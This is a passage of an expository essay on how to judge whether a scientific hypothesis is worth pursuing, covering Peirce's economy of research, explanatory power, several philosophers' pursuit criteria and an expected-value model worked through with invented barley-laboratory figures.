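The less probable hypothesis should be tested first because its probability per day of testing is higher, 0.1 against 0.02. If New York had only one chance in a hundred, starting with it would take 30.7 days on average, and the order should change. So a low probability is not an advantage in itself here, but a quick test can make up for it.

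Refuting an unlikely hypothesis can also help with the others. Peirce said that scholars deciphering cuneiform had gained a lot by quickly refuting one or two unlikely hypotheses. In the antenna case, nobody would have trusted the Big Bang explanation while the pigeons were still a possible cause.

Some hypotheses are too improbable to be worth testing. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce imagined a man who claims to turn lead into gold, and said he would reply, "My dear sir, I haven't time to make gold." Peirce added that even here the low likelihood would count only because it makes the test a poor use of time. An evidence-based grader would probably reject the alchemist's claim too, but Peirce's reason could still justify testing another improbable claim that someone could check in an afternoon.

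### The 1879 rule

Long before these lectures, Peirce had worked out a mathematical theory of research spending in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*. It appeared in a Coast Survey report in 1879, and the journal *Operations Research* reprinted it in 1967. It analyses how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes it as an economic model of how to select research projects, and suggests that it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), it went almost unnoticed for about a century, until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote about it in the 1970s.

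Peirce's rule is to work on whichever problem currently offers the greatest gain in useful knowledge per unit of cost, a ratio he called its "economic urgency". As work on a problem continues, further improvements usually cost more and are worth less, so its urgency falls. When its urgency has fallen to that of another problem, the researcher should divide effort between the two so that their urgencies stay equal.

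Suppose a laboratory has five weeks to divide between problems A and B. Every week costs the same, and the gains, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| Week spent on the problem | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 7 |
| 2nd | 6 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 2 |
| 4th | 2 | 1 |
| 5th | 1 | 1 |

The best plan is three weeks on A and two on B, for a total gain of 20 + 11 = 31. The last week on each problem then adds the same gain, 4. Moving one week from either problem to the other would lower the total to 29. Spending all five weeks on A would give only 23, even though A is the more valuable problem at the start.

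Now suppose the laboratory gets two more weeks, and someone proposes problem C, with gains of 8, 5 and 2 in its first three weeks. Both weeks should go to C, since another week on A or B would bring only 2. After that, another week on any of the three problems would bring 2. Peirce himself concluded that a promising new problem should get all the attention until it is no more urgent than the old ones.

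The *Note* is mainly about measurement, where the gain is a reduction in the probable error, r, a measure of how far a result is likely to be from the truth. Under Peirce's assumptions about how value and cost change with precision,

urgency = (h/k) × r⁴ / √(a + r²),

where h reflects the value of the answer, k reflects the cost of the investigation, and a is a constant. When r is large, urgency is roughly proportional to r³, and when r is small, to r⁴. Halving the error therefore reduces the urgency by a factor of between 8 and 16, while halving the value of the answer reduces it only by a factor of 2. Peirce concluded that ignorance of a question matters much more to its urgency than either value or cost. He applied the theory to his own pendulums, to decide how long to swing one with its heavy end up and how long with its heavy end down.

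Peirce extended the theory to other research by analogy. Applying it to hypotheses is harder than the table suggests, because nobody knows the gains in advance. The rule also assumes that researchers can divide their effort finely and that each extra week brings less than the one before. The barley test may not fit that assumption. Researchers could learn almost nothing in the first five weeks and nearly everything in the sixth, so a laboratory that chose its work one week at a time might never start the test.

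The theory also depends on what counts as a gain. Peirce ended the *Note* by saying he had assumed the aim was to find the truth. He wrote that the economics are entirely different for people who do research to win personal distinction, and that such people seemed to understand this well enough already.

### Does explaining more make a hypothesis more likely?

Gilbert Harman introduced the name "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In the simplest form of this inference, a scientist compares the available explanations of some data and concludes that the best one is probably true. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, traces the method to Charles Darwin, who defended his theory partly by the range of facts it explained and pointed out that physicists had arrived at the wave theory of light in the same way. If the inference is sound,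 a grader should treat explanatory power as support for a hypothesis, even before any new experiment.

Nyrup (2014, published 2015), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, argues that explanatory power mainly justifies pursuing a hypothesis. In inference to the best explanation, the "best" hypothesis has to be the one that would give the most understanding if it were true, because the inference would be trivial if "best" meant "most probable". But it is not obvious why the world should be arranged to suit our understanding. Many theories that scientists once thought excellent explanations contradict each other, so most of them must be false. For example, a polymer of water would have explained polywater's strange properties well, but no such polymer existed.

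This difficulty does not arise if explanatory power is a reason to pursue a hypothesis. Nyrup compares the choice to a treasure hunt. A treasure is equally likely to lie on either of two islands, and the hunters can search only one. Acid soil on one island would have damaged the treasure, so it would be worth 100 there and 200 on the other. The expected value of searching is 50 on the acid island and 100 on the other, so the hunters should search the island without acid soil, although the treasure is no more likely to be there. Similarly, if two hypotheses are equally probable and would take the same resources to test, scientists should test the one that would explain more, because they would gain more if it were true. Nyrup also builds this reasoning into a formula for expected epistemic value.

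Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot", since the true one may not have occurred to anyone. Defenders of inference to the best explanation can reply that the inference shows only that a hypothesis is more likely to be true than its available rivals, or closer to the truth. Peter Lipton made the stronger argument that scientists think of new hypotheses with the help of theories that earlier inferences of this kind selected. If those inferences were reliable, the new hypotheses should tend to be good too.

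Another answer appeals to the success of science. Paul Thagard argued that if scientific inquiry generally leads to truth, and inference to the best explanation is central to it, then that inference leads to truth as well. Nyrup replies that a reliable process can contain parts that serve some other purpose. A medical laboratory may give accurate results and depend on a clerk who decides which samples to test first, but this does not mean that the clerk can diagnose patients. Explanatory power could similarly help scientists decide which hypotheses to test first, while experiments make science reliable. The success of science is therefore compatible with both views, so defenders of inference to the best explanation need cases in which scientists rightly accepted a theory because it explained well.

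Explanatory power could be a reason both to pursue a hypothesis and to believe it, and Nyrup does not claim to have refuted the inference from explanatory power to truth. Lange defends some role for explanatory power in confirmation, and a modest version of the view treats it as only one consideration among several. If that version is right, explanatory power should count twice in judging whether to pursue a hypothesis, because it makes the hypothesis somewhat more probable and makes its truth more valuable to learn. If Nyrup's account is complete, only the second effect is real, and a grader that raises its probability estimate whenever a hypothesis would explain a lot will be too confident in such hypotheses.

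## Proposed criteria for a hypothesis worth pursuing

Explanatory power is one of many features that philosophers have proposed as reasons to pursue a hypothesis. Since the 1970s, several philosophers have built such features into general accounts of pursuit-worthiness. Most of them had in mind large theories that people develop over decades, so their criteria need some adapting before they apply to a hypothesis that a language model has just written.

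### Solving problems quickly

Laudan's account concerns research traditions, families of theories that share basic assumptions and methods. A tradition's effectiveness is how well it solves problems overall, and its rate of progress is how fast its effectiveness has improved recently. Laudan held that it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals, even if it is less effective.

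Suppose an old research tradition has solved 200 problems in a century and now solves about one a year, while a new one has solved six in two years. It is rational to work on the new tradition because it is solving problems three times as fast, even though the old one has solved far more in total.

Laudan supported his argument with historical examples, two of which Šešelja recounts in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*. Galileo's physics probably explained less than Aristotle's, but it quickly solved some problems that were anomalies for its rivals. Dalton's atomic theory faced serious anomalies, but it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which the dominant theory of chemical affinities did not. Anyone who compared only the theories' overall records would have advised scientists to ignore both Galileo's physics and Dalton's atomic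 theory.

General relativity is a harder case because, after a successful first decade, it stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 and drifted out of mainstream physics. It revived later in the 1950s. Duerr and Fischer point out that if pursuit-worthiness required a high rate of progress, the theory would not have been worth pursuing during those thirty years. But a theory can progress slowly just because few people are working on it.

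Laudan can partly answer this objection because, as Šešelja notes, he offered a high rate of progress as a sufficient reason for pursuit, not a necessary one. His rule therefore does not rule out working on general relativity, but it gives no reason to do so. The rule can also favour only one tradition at a time, although a field may reasonably pursue several. The philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt went further and denied that a high rate is even sufficient.

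One possible fix is to divide the number of problems solved by the number of researchers. If 300 people solve 30 problems a year with a fashionable theory, and two people solve one with a neglected theory, the neglected theory solves five times as many per person. This would help general relativity in 1940, but it can't score a hypothesis nobody has worked on, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

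### Fertility and analogy

Ernan McMullin (1976) instead judged ideas by their future potential, which he called heuristic appraisal. According to a summary quoted in the blog post *What Should We Do in Science?*, an idea is worth pursuing if it is relatively likely to lead to interesting extensions, shows promise of handling the field's outstanding problems, or might unify separate areas or open up a new one.

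The case for judging fertility separately from truth is that a hypothesis can have one without the other. The philosopher Thomas Nickles observed that scientists knew from the start that some of their most fertile theories were false or inconsistent, while some correct results led nowhere. A grader that scored only the probability of truth would rate those theories too low and those results too high.

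Polywater is a difficult case for the fertility criterion. In 1969 it seemed to open new areas of research in chemistry and biology, and hundreds of scientists worked on it, but they were studying contaminated water. People can easily mistake how much research an idea inspires for how much anyone will learn from it. Fertility is also easy to claim, since a language model can write a page of possible extensions for almost any hypothesis.

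In papers from 1990 and 1992, Whitt proposed more specific signs of promise. A theory should be empirically fertile, meaning roughly that it keeps suggesting new things to observe or explain. It should also be conceptually viable, with ideas clear and coherent enough to work with. Several rival theories can be promising at once by these criteria, but not by Laudan's rule. Whitt also thought a promising theory should guide further research, for example through a good analogy.

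Christiaan Huygens used the behaviour of water and sound waves to explain light. The analogy suggested that light should bend around obstacles, which it does. It also suggested that light needs something to travel through, as sound needs air, and physicists spent much of the nineteenth century theorising about this "ether". In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, and physicists eventually gave up the idea. The analogy itself didn't show which suggestion was right, but both were specific enough to test, which is probably the most one can ask of an analogy.

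### Potential coherence

Šešelja and Straßer start from Laurence BonJour's theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. In a coherent system the beliefs are consistent, many inferences connect them, and few anomalies remain unexplained. New theories usually do badly by this standard, as Galileo's and Dalton's did. Šešelja and Straßer therefore look for signs that a theory could become coherent. They compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which lacks colour and detail but may already show depth in a way that the finished paintings around it do not.

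They propose four criteria:

- **Potential explanatory power:** the theory explains something its rivals explain badly or not at all, or it treats a central problem of the field in a new way.
- **Potential inferential density:** a unified core of hypotheses explains many things, or the theory connects with other theories, especially ones its rivals have failed to connect with.
- **Potential consistency:** the theory is consistent with itself and with established theories in other fields. Consistency adds to a theory's promise, but a young theory loses nothing at first for internal contradictions, or for conflict with a rival in the same field.
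- **Programmatic character:** the theory comes with methods for working on the problems it still has.

They justify these criteria by arguing that even the best accepted theories sometimes fail, and scientists should have alternatives ready when that happens. A theory that is strong where the dominant theory is weak makes a good backup, because those weaknesses may eventually cause the dominant theory to fail.

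Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift did well on these criteria in the 1920s. It explained why similar fossils occur on opposite sides of an ocean. Rival theories required land bridges that had once joined the continents, which conflicted with isostasy, the principle that the Earth's crust floats on denser material below.

Many geologists objected that continents could not plough through the hard ocean floor. Wegener used other people's measurements to estimate that the ocean crust was at most 5 kilometres thick and the continental blocks about 100, which meant the continents would move mostly through the fluid layer underneath. His model looks quite wrong today, but it fitted what geologists knew then, and they could tell from it what to investigate next.

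Šešelja and Straßer expect more of a theory as it gets older. Its researchers should either solve some of its problems or find better ways to work on them. Continental drift met this standard too. Arthur Holmes proposed that currents in the Earth's mantle moved the continents, and after expeditions in the early 1930s the Dutch geologist Vening Meinesz concluded that such currents must exist. Hardly anyone worked on drift in the 1940s, so the lack of progress in that decade is only weak evidence against the theory.

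The criteria also give a reason to treat two inconsistent theories differently. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom combined classical and quantum principles that contradicted each other, but it predicted better than any competitor and came with a plan for improving it. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had once passed close to the Earth, and used this to explain stories such as the parting of the Red Sea. His theory conflicted with Newton's laws and had little to offset this, since nobody had established that the events in those stories took place and he had no systematic method for studying them.

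Toy models are a harder case. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated residents move house if too few of their neighbours resemble them, and even mild preferences can produce strong segregation. Duerr and Fischer point out that models like this are worth exploring even though everyone knows they grossly distort reality. Such a model is unlikely to become an accepted theory of real cities, so criteria based on future acceptability will undervalue it.

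The criteria are also open to interpretation. Šešelja and Straßer deliberately leave terms such as "unified core" and "benchmark problem" undefined because their meaning depends on the field and the period, so two geologists in 1925 could have applied the same four criteria to continental drift and reached opposite conclusions.

### Weighing virtues against costs

Duerr and Fischer think any account of pursuit-worthiness should explain what the benefits and costs are, who assesses them, and how to compare them. In their account, the benefits are theoretical virtues such as accuracy, explanatory power, unifying power, coherence, fertility and simplicity. A theory usually needs to have these virtues before scientists accept it, but for pursuit it is enough that scientists can reasonably expect further work to bring them out.

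They define costs as mental effort and estimate it using many of the same virtues. A simple theory is easier to calculate with. A theory that fits established science lets researchers use existing results, and an analogy may let them reuse tools. Simplicity therefore counts both as a benefit in itself and as a way to reduce effort.

Some benefits do not depend on the idea succeeding. For example, studying a toy model may improve methods of calculation. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a lot from searching for the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted, whether they found it or ruled it out.

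Duerr and Fischer describe an evaluator who combines the virtues without a formula. She gives each virtue a rough weight, then checks the weights against theories she regards as great achievements and against her wider views about science. Suppose she gives simplicity most of the weight but also regards general relativity as a model of good science. Its equations are much harder to work with than Newton's, so she has to reduce the weight, explain in what sense the theory is simple, or admire it less. She keeps adjusting until her weights, her judgments of particular theories, and her wider views fit together reasonably well.

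This process makes judgement more disciplined, but two careful evaluators can still disagree. The Copernican system was simpler than the Ptolemaic one as a qualitative explanation of how planets move, but about equally complicated for predicting their exact positions. Einstein and Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions but disagreed about whether it was coherent. Duerr and Fischer regard such disagreement as rational. A reward model also gives weight to features such as simplicity and coherence, but it learns the weights from reviewers' choices, and ordinary training doesn't make it reconcile those weights with examples of great science.

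The argument for the account is that if you want theories with these virtues, you should work on ideas that show some sign of leading to them at a reasonable cost. This argument is hard to dispute, but its definition of cost is too narrow for many real decisions. Duerr and Fischer consider the effort of an ideal scientist and leave money and equipment to future work. They also set aside what Fleisher calls social reasons for pursuit. In 1981, one of the best reasons to study the bacterial theory of ulcers was that patients in Perth were already having endoscopies. Their list does include ease of testing, as part of testability, but this often depends on the hospital rather than the theory.

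### Faults in asking and answering

DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, start from the ways people criticise research. Their "apokritic" model, from the Greek for "answer", treats pursuing an idea as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions. Criticism arises when someone breaks those norms. They illustrate the model with grant review, neuroscience and sociology. One advantage of the model is that researchers can use it to learn what to improve, which they can't learn from a low score for promise.

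In the barley proposal, for example, the fungicide that kills the fungus might also damage the roots and let in more salt. Sodium in the leaves could then rise even if the fungus has no effect on salt uptake. A reviewer can point this out without judging how probable or important the hypothesis is. The remedy is to give the same fungicide to barley that has no fungus and compare the results.

The apokritic model is less useful when a laboratory has forty faultless proposals and time for three. Duerr and Fischer object that obligations and prohibitions do not show how to choose between competing projects, or what to do about a project with both merits and faults. They also criticise DiMarco and Khalifa for making the norms depend on what scientists are able to do. If nobody yet has the mathematics to tackle a question, what matters is how much effort it would take to learn it. These objections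 seem right if the aim is to rank proposals. But for rejecting bad proposals and repairing mediocre ones, the model may well be more useful than a list of virtues.

### Who pursues what, and for which goals

The accounts so far mostly concern whether a theory is worth pursuing for science in general. Šešelja and colleagues suggest a broader form, in which it is rational for a person or group Y to pursue X if and only if doing so is conducive to goals Z that Y actually has.

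X can be a theory, a correlation, a technology or an experiment. A correlation between smoking and lung cancer can be worth investigating before anyone has a promising theory to explain it. Developing nuclear weapons produced evidence for theories in nuclear physics, but someone can object to pursuing the weapons on ethical grounds and still support pursuing the physics, as long as there are other ways to get the evidence. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) proposes assessing an experiment by what scientists would learn from it, how likely it is to succeed and whether it is feasible. The barley hypothesis may be worth pursuing even if the fungicide experiment is not worth running as first proposed.

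Changing Y matters because people's values and circumstances differ. A biologist who objects to experiments on live animals may have good reason to avoid a project that serves the goals of her field. Funders are a special case because their decision affects whether a project is feasible. A funder that marked a proposal down for lacking money would be reasoning in a circle, so it should ask how promising the project would be with its funding.

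Z can include practical goals as well as knowledge. A search for extraterrestrial intelligence might greatly interest scientists and still be a poor choice for an agency that wants useful technology. Finding out whether the fungus pumps sodium is a good use of six weeks for a plant biologist, but a farmer with salty fields mainly wants barley that grows there. For that goal, it might be better to put the fungus into a salt-sensitive strain, see whether the plants survive, and study the mechanism later.

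"Conducive" is ambiguous too. It can mean that pursuing X serves the goals better than the alternatives would, or just that it serves them well enough. If one hypothesis explains more and another is easier to test, there may be no best one until someone decides how much each quality matters. Both could still pass a threshold, but best-of-N selection has to pick one.

The pattern shows what a verdict omits, but it does not help predict which ideas will serve the goals. An evaluator still needs criteria like those above to do that.

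### Could the criteria defeat themselves?

In 2022 the philosopher Jamie Shaw used an argument inspired by Paul Feyerabend to challenge the idea that there can be even minimal criteria for pursuit. As *What Should We Do in Science?* presents the argument, evaluators have to judge new ideas by current views about which problems are important, which theories are established and what counts as an explanation. But a new idea may overturn those views. The right standards would then be the ones that result from the research, so nobody could know whether the idea was worth pursuing until afterwards.

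Pursuing a hypothesis can improve the standards by which people judge it, as happened with Galileo's telescope. When Galileo began to report what he saw through it, there was no theory of lenses to explain why anyone should trust it. By the standards of the day, a critic could reasonably have said that his observations were not yet evidence. Šešelja notes that the discoveries themselves encouraged the study of lenses, which later helped to justify them.

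*What Should We Do in Science?* replies that the argument assumes radical changes in scientific knowledge, although nobody can know in advance how much science will change. The argument also assumes that evaluators need to predict results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially viable, but evaluators can judge whether an experiment is likely to settle the question, and that can be enough to justify the experiment.

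The replies work well for modest hypotheses. The barley test, for example, does not depend on any theory that a result about a fungus is likely to overturn. The replies work less well for the rare ideas that would change a whole field, which Feyerabend cared about most. Shaw tries to identify the contexts in which criteria could make research more efficient, so he does not reject them altogether. His argument is strongest against a fixed list that every new idea has to satisfy.

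### Ugly models in particle physics

In *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, the philosopher Martin King (2025) agrees with Shaw that a general account may be impossible, but bases his argument on recent physics. Physicists confirmed the Higgs boson in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Since then, they have found no convincing evidence of anything beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. A proposed successor to the LHC might not reach much higher energies until the 2070s.

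Experiments have ruled out many of the more elegant alternatives to the Standard Model. Those that remain are often complicated, narrow in scope or invented to fix one problem, and King calls them "ugly". He argues that an ugly model can be worth pursuing if it represents a class of possible solutions to an existing problem and is either easy to test now or radically new.

One of King's examples is a model of dark matter, the unseen mass that seems to hold galaxies together. After experiments had effectively excluded the simplest version, physicists added more particles and more adjustable quantities. In 2018 a search of 25 million combinations of values found only 2,500 that existing data allowed, or 0.01 per cent. Few would call the model plausible, although that figure is not the probability that the model is true. King still thinks it is worth pursuing, because the LHC can test the remaining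 combinations at little extra cost and any sign of dark matter would be a huge discovery.

Another example is the idea that gravity makes matter and antimatter repel each other, which conflicts with general relativity. When physicists proposed models of this kind, nobody had antimatter stable enough for a precise test. Later, a team at CERN learned to make and trap antihydrogen routinely. They could then open the top and bottom of the trap and count how many atoms came out of each. If antimatter falls like ordinary matter, about 80 per cent should leave through the bottom. In 2023 the team reported that antimatter does fall, and that data like theirs would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ if gravity repelled it as strongly as it attracts matter. Almost everyone had expected this result, but the test was still worth running because it was straightforward and CERN already had the antimatter.

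The "relaxion", proposed in 2015, attracted physicists because it was a new way to approach an old problem, why the Higgs boson is so light. It is a hypothetical field that would explain the lightness by letting the Higgs mass settle during the early expansion of the universe. In the simplest version, the universe has to grow by a factor of e about 10³³ times over, while most cosmological models need only 50 or 60 such increases. Physicists worked on the idea anyway and produced many variants that tried to remove this difficulty.

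King's last example began in 2015, when certain particle decays seemed to produce electrons more often than muons, their heavier relatives, although the Standard Model predicts equal rates. The discrepancy was 2.6 standard deviations, and later about 3, but physicists normally require 5 to claim a discovery. Physicists proposed models that fitted the discrepancy but fitted other data badly. King remarks that models like these create new problems as they solve one, so their rate of problem-solving in Laudan's sense is effectively zero. More recent analyses agree with the Standard Model.

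These cases are good evidence that the weight of each criterion depends on the state of the field, but weaker evidence against the criteria themselves. Peirce had already recommended testing improbable hypotheses when the tests need few resources, and radical novelty resembles McMullin's idea of opening up new territory. King also assumes that physicists should continue with this kind of physics and asks only which models they should work on, so his argument cannot rule out that the money would do more good elsewhere.

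King warns against maximising either quality, because the easiest hypotheses to test are probably trivial and the most novel are probably very unlikely. A reward model trained to give the most novel hypothesis the highest score would therefore probably favour very unlikely ones. The antimatter case raises another difficulty, because a grader given only the hypothesis would have no information about CERN's equipment.

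### The criteria compared

In the table, "support" means evidence that the hypothesis itself is true. The last column lists what a person or program could check before anyone runs the proposed test.

| Criterion | What it asks | Does it need support? | What could be checked beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of problem-solving (Laudan) | Is this line of research solving problems faster than its rivals? | Yes, in the form of recent successes | The record, if there is one |
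| Fertility (McMullin, Whitt) | Is it likely to lead to new predictions, extensions or fields? | No | Whether the claimed extensions really follow from the hypothesis |
| Conceptual viability (Whitt) | Are its ideas clear and coherent enough to work with? | No | Undefined terms and contradictions |
| Heuristic analogy (Whitt) | Does a better-understood case suggest what to try next? | No | Whether the familiar case is described correctly, and how the new one differs |
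| Potential explanatory power (Šešelja and Straßer) | Does it explain something rivals explain badly, or a central problem in a new way? | No, but the facts it explains must be real | Evidence for those facts, and the rival explanations |
| Potential inferential density (Šešelja and Straßer) | Do a few assumptions explain a lot, and do they connect with other theories? | No | The number of separate assumptions, and whether each connection holds |
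| Potential consistency (Šešelja and Straßer) | Does it agree with itself and with established theories in other fields? | No | Known conflicts, and whether they matter |
| Programmatic character (Šešelja and Straßer) | Is there a way to work on its remaining problems? | No | Whether the proposal names the problems and gives usable methods |
| Expected virtues against costs (Duerr and Fischer) | Would the likely gains justify the effort? | No, though early evidence helps | The reasons given for each estimate |
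| Norms of inquiry (DiMarco and Khalifa) | Is the question a proper one, and could the method answer it? | No | Existing answers, false assumptions and missing controls |
| Immediate testability (King) | Can existing data or equipment test it cheaply? | No | Clear predictions, available equipment and cost |
| Radical novelty (King) | Does it take a new approach to an existing problem? | No | Earlier work that takes the same approach |

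## How evidence, value and cost combine in a judgement of pursuit

A hypothesis can meet most of the criteria in the table without any evidence that it is true. A defender of evidence-based grading might suspect that meeting them is itself weak evidence of truth. If testable, fertile hypotheses tend to be true more often than others, a grader could keep scoring hypotheses on evidential support and lose very little.

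### Reasons to pursue that are not reasons to believe

Fleisher argues that reasons to pursue a theory are different in kind from evidence for it. On the usual definition, a fact is evidence for a theory if it makes the theory more probable, but a fact can be a reason to work on a theory without making it more probable.

Testability is the simplest case. Most testable theories are false, so learning that a theory is testable hardly raises its probability. But a good test gives scientists new evidence even when it refutes the theory.

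Analogies work in a similar way. Physicists who pictured gas molecules as billiard balls could use the mechanics of collisions, which they already understood, to derive predictions about gases. Following Whitt, Fleisher says that a good analogy starts from something familiar and well supported, maps clearly onto the new subject, and leaves some features open for later work. Researchers can test its predictions and learn even from those that fail.

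Anomalies, the facts that a theory explains badly, are evidence against the theory, but they can also be reasons to work on it. Fleisher takes this idea from Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*. The astronomers Tycho Brahe and Jean-Baptiste Morin put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but disliked the devices their theory needed to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. They tried to remove this weakness with methods borrowed from Copernicus and Kepler. Their work was fruitful, although the theory was false and the failure to repair it became further evidence against it.

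The anomaly example shows that an anomaly can count against a theory and still be a reason to pursue it. But it would be strange to score theories higher for having more anomalies, since a theory with fifty is not a better prospect than one with five. Anomalies mostly help scientists decide where to work once they have another reason to take the theory seriously, and Fleisher concedes that calling such a theory "promising" stretches the meaning of the word.

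Fleisher also includes reasons that depend on what other scientists are doing. Suppose that in 1980 a reasonable person would have given the bacterial theory of ulcers a 15 per cent chance of being true. Almost nobody was working on it. This was some evidence against the theory, since researchers tend to avoid ideas they think unlikely, but it also meant that a newcomer could contribute more by studying bacteria than by joining the many researchers studying acid. Scientists may also pursue a theory to stop their field from settling on an answer too early, or to start a useful argument.

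Fleisher calls all of these "inquisitive reasons", which are reasons to do something because it will probably help an inquiry succeed, as long as it helps in the right kind of way.

### Are these reasons merely practical?

The qualification about the right kind of way is meant to rule out benefits such as a good lunch. Fleisher imagines a scientist who works slightly better after one and must choose between two theories, one of which she would study in a laboratory near her favourite sandwich shop. Choosing that theory would promote successful inquiry, but the shop hardly seems to be a scientific reason for the choice. Fleisher's explanation is that people can weigh only so many considerations and tend to give small ones too much weight, so the standards of inquiry rule out whole classes of them.

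This matters to Fleisher because many philosophers think only evidence can be an epistemic reason, roughly one that counts from the standpoint of knowledge. They would class testability with the sandwich shop, as a practical reason. Fleisher disagrees and describes an archaeologist, Archer, who can study either of two theories about the origin of a style of pottery. He could go somewhere warm to study a theory that plenty of people are already working on, or somewhere cold to study one where he could contribute a great deal. Archer cares about the weather and not about the truth. We can still criticise him as an inquirer if he chooses the warm place, so the reason to study the neglected theory does not depend on what he wants.

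Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues instead that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. One reason to think so, summarised in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, is that people usually criticise an investigation in practical terms, for example by calling it a waste of time. Another is that we can explain how inquiry works without special epistemic norms for it. Nyrup also treats pursuit as a matter of practical rationality, because it concerns what to do, although its goals can be purely intellectual.

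Whether reasons for pursuit are practical or epistemic makes little difference to grading hypotheses, because both sides can accept that a reason to test a hypothesis need not make it more probable. The dispute may matter a little more for costs. Someone who thinks all reasons for pursuit are practical can weigh knowledge and money on one scale, while someone who thinks they are epistemic may want to report the two separately.

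### How evidence comes back in

A defender of evidence can reply that pursuit is worthwhile only if it has a decent chance of achieving something, and that estimating that chance takes evidence. This is a better reply than calling the reasons for pursuit practical. Marshall and Warren, for example, needed some reason to think the bacterial theory might be true, because antibiotics would cure ulcers only if the theory was true.

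Fleisher accepts part of this. The testability of the bacterial theory was weak evidence that the theory was true, but strong evidence that Marshall and Warren ought to pursue it. A grader that scores pursuit-worthiness well is therefore still weighing evidence, but evidence that a hypothesis is worth testing rather than that it is true.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a lone scientist who wants true beliefs should work on the best-supported theory, because working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. On his view, it makes sense to work on a less likely theory only when other people are working on the likely one.

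Nyrup replies that scientists learn a truth when a reliable test shows that a hypothesis is false. They may also have little left to learn from a well-established theory and a lot to learn from an untested one. These replies seem right, but they depend on the test being reliable, and scientists need evidence for that too.

So a judgement of pursuit has to give some weight to evidential support. The harder, quantitative question is how much a low probability should count against a large possible gain.

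### The decision model

In the 2015 paper on explanatory reasoning, Nyrup proposed a formula for the expected epistemic value of pursuing a hypothesis. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, subtract the expected practical cost, in the spirit of Peirce's economy of research. Their model assumes that work on a hypothesis H can end in three ways. Scientists may accept H, reject it, or remain agnostic because the results do not settle the matter. Then

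pursuit-worthiness of H = EEV − EPC,

EEV = Pr(acc) × V(acc) + Pr(rej) × V(rej) + Pr(agn) × V(agn),

EPC = Pr(acc) × C(acc) + Pr(rej) × C(rej) + Pr(agn) × C(agn).

The terms mean the following:

- **EEV** is the expected epistemic value, the average gain in knowledge or understanding, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
- **EPC** is the expected practical cost in time, labour, money and equipment, weighted in the same way.
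- **Pr(acc), Pr(rej) and Pr(agn)** are the probabilities that scientists who pursue H will end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining agnostic. They add up to 1.
- **V(acc), V(rej) and V(agn)** are the epistemic values of those outcomes, given what the scientists want to know.
- **C(acc), C(rej) and C(agn)** are the practical costs of reaching them.

The costs can differ because some hypotheses are easy to confirm if true and hard to reject if false. Someone looking for a lost manuscript in an archive can stop as soon as it turns up, but has to open every box before concluding that it isn't there.

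Pr(acc) can differ from the probability that H is true, because a clumsy test may lead scientists to reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. Nyrup's later version of the model therefore splits each outcome according to whether H is true, which gives six possibilities, from accepting a truth to rejecting a falsehood. It also lets evaluators count only changes in what scientists think, so an investigation that changes no one's view has a gain of zero.

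The philosophers' criteria affect different terms. Explaining a lot or opening up new work would raise a hypothesis's V(acc). Clear predictions make agnosticism less likely, and simplicity may lower all the costs. Support mainly affects the probabilities. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues make this point about plausibility, which, other things being equal, raises the expected value of pursuit by making acceptance more likely.

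The model does not specify what anyone should value, so two reviewers could agree on every probability in the formula and still rank the hypotheses differently. Lichtenstein argues that when scientists choose different theories, they often seem to disagree about which is more successful now, but actually disagree about which will do better later or which questions matter most.

### Three hypotheses

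A plant laboratory, for example, might have three untested hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that a well-known effect in barley also occurs in a closely related grass. B proposes a new mechanism that would matter to many other researchers if it existed. C contradicts something basic in cell biology. Costs and gains are both measured in weeks of work, so a gain of 40 means that the laboratory would spend up to 40 weeks to have that knowledge for certain. All the figures are invented.

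| Hypothesis | Probability that it is true | Gain if true | Gain if false | Cost of test | Expected gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.15 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| C | 0.02 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.49 | −7.51 |

Each test is decisive, meaning that it always shows correctly whether the hypothesis is true. Agnosticism then drops out, and the probability of acceptance equals p, the probability that the hypothesis is true. If the test costs the same whatever the result, the formula becomes

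net value = p × (gain if true) + (1 − p) × (gain if false) − cost.

For B, this is 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 2 − 3 = 4.7.

A grader that scores support ranks the hypotheses A, B, C, while one that scores net value ranks them B, A, C. More evidence for A would not change the second ranking. The laboratory already more or less knows whether A is true, and the answer has little value, so even certainty would raise A's net value only from 0.9 to 1.

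C comes last in both rankings, although it would be the most valuable discovery of the three. Its test takes ten weeks and has an expected gain of about two and a half. With the same probability and test length, the laboratory should prefer C to A only if C's gain if true exceeded 520. Judging by pursuit-worthiness therefore does not justify testing every wild idea.

The ranking of A and B does not require a very accurate probability. B beats A whenever

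40p + 2(1 − p) − 3 > 0.9,

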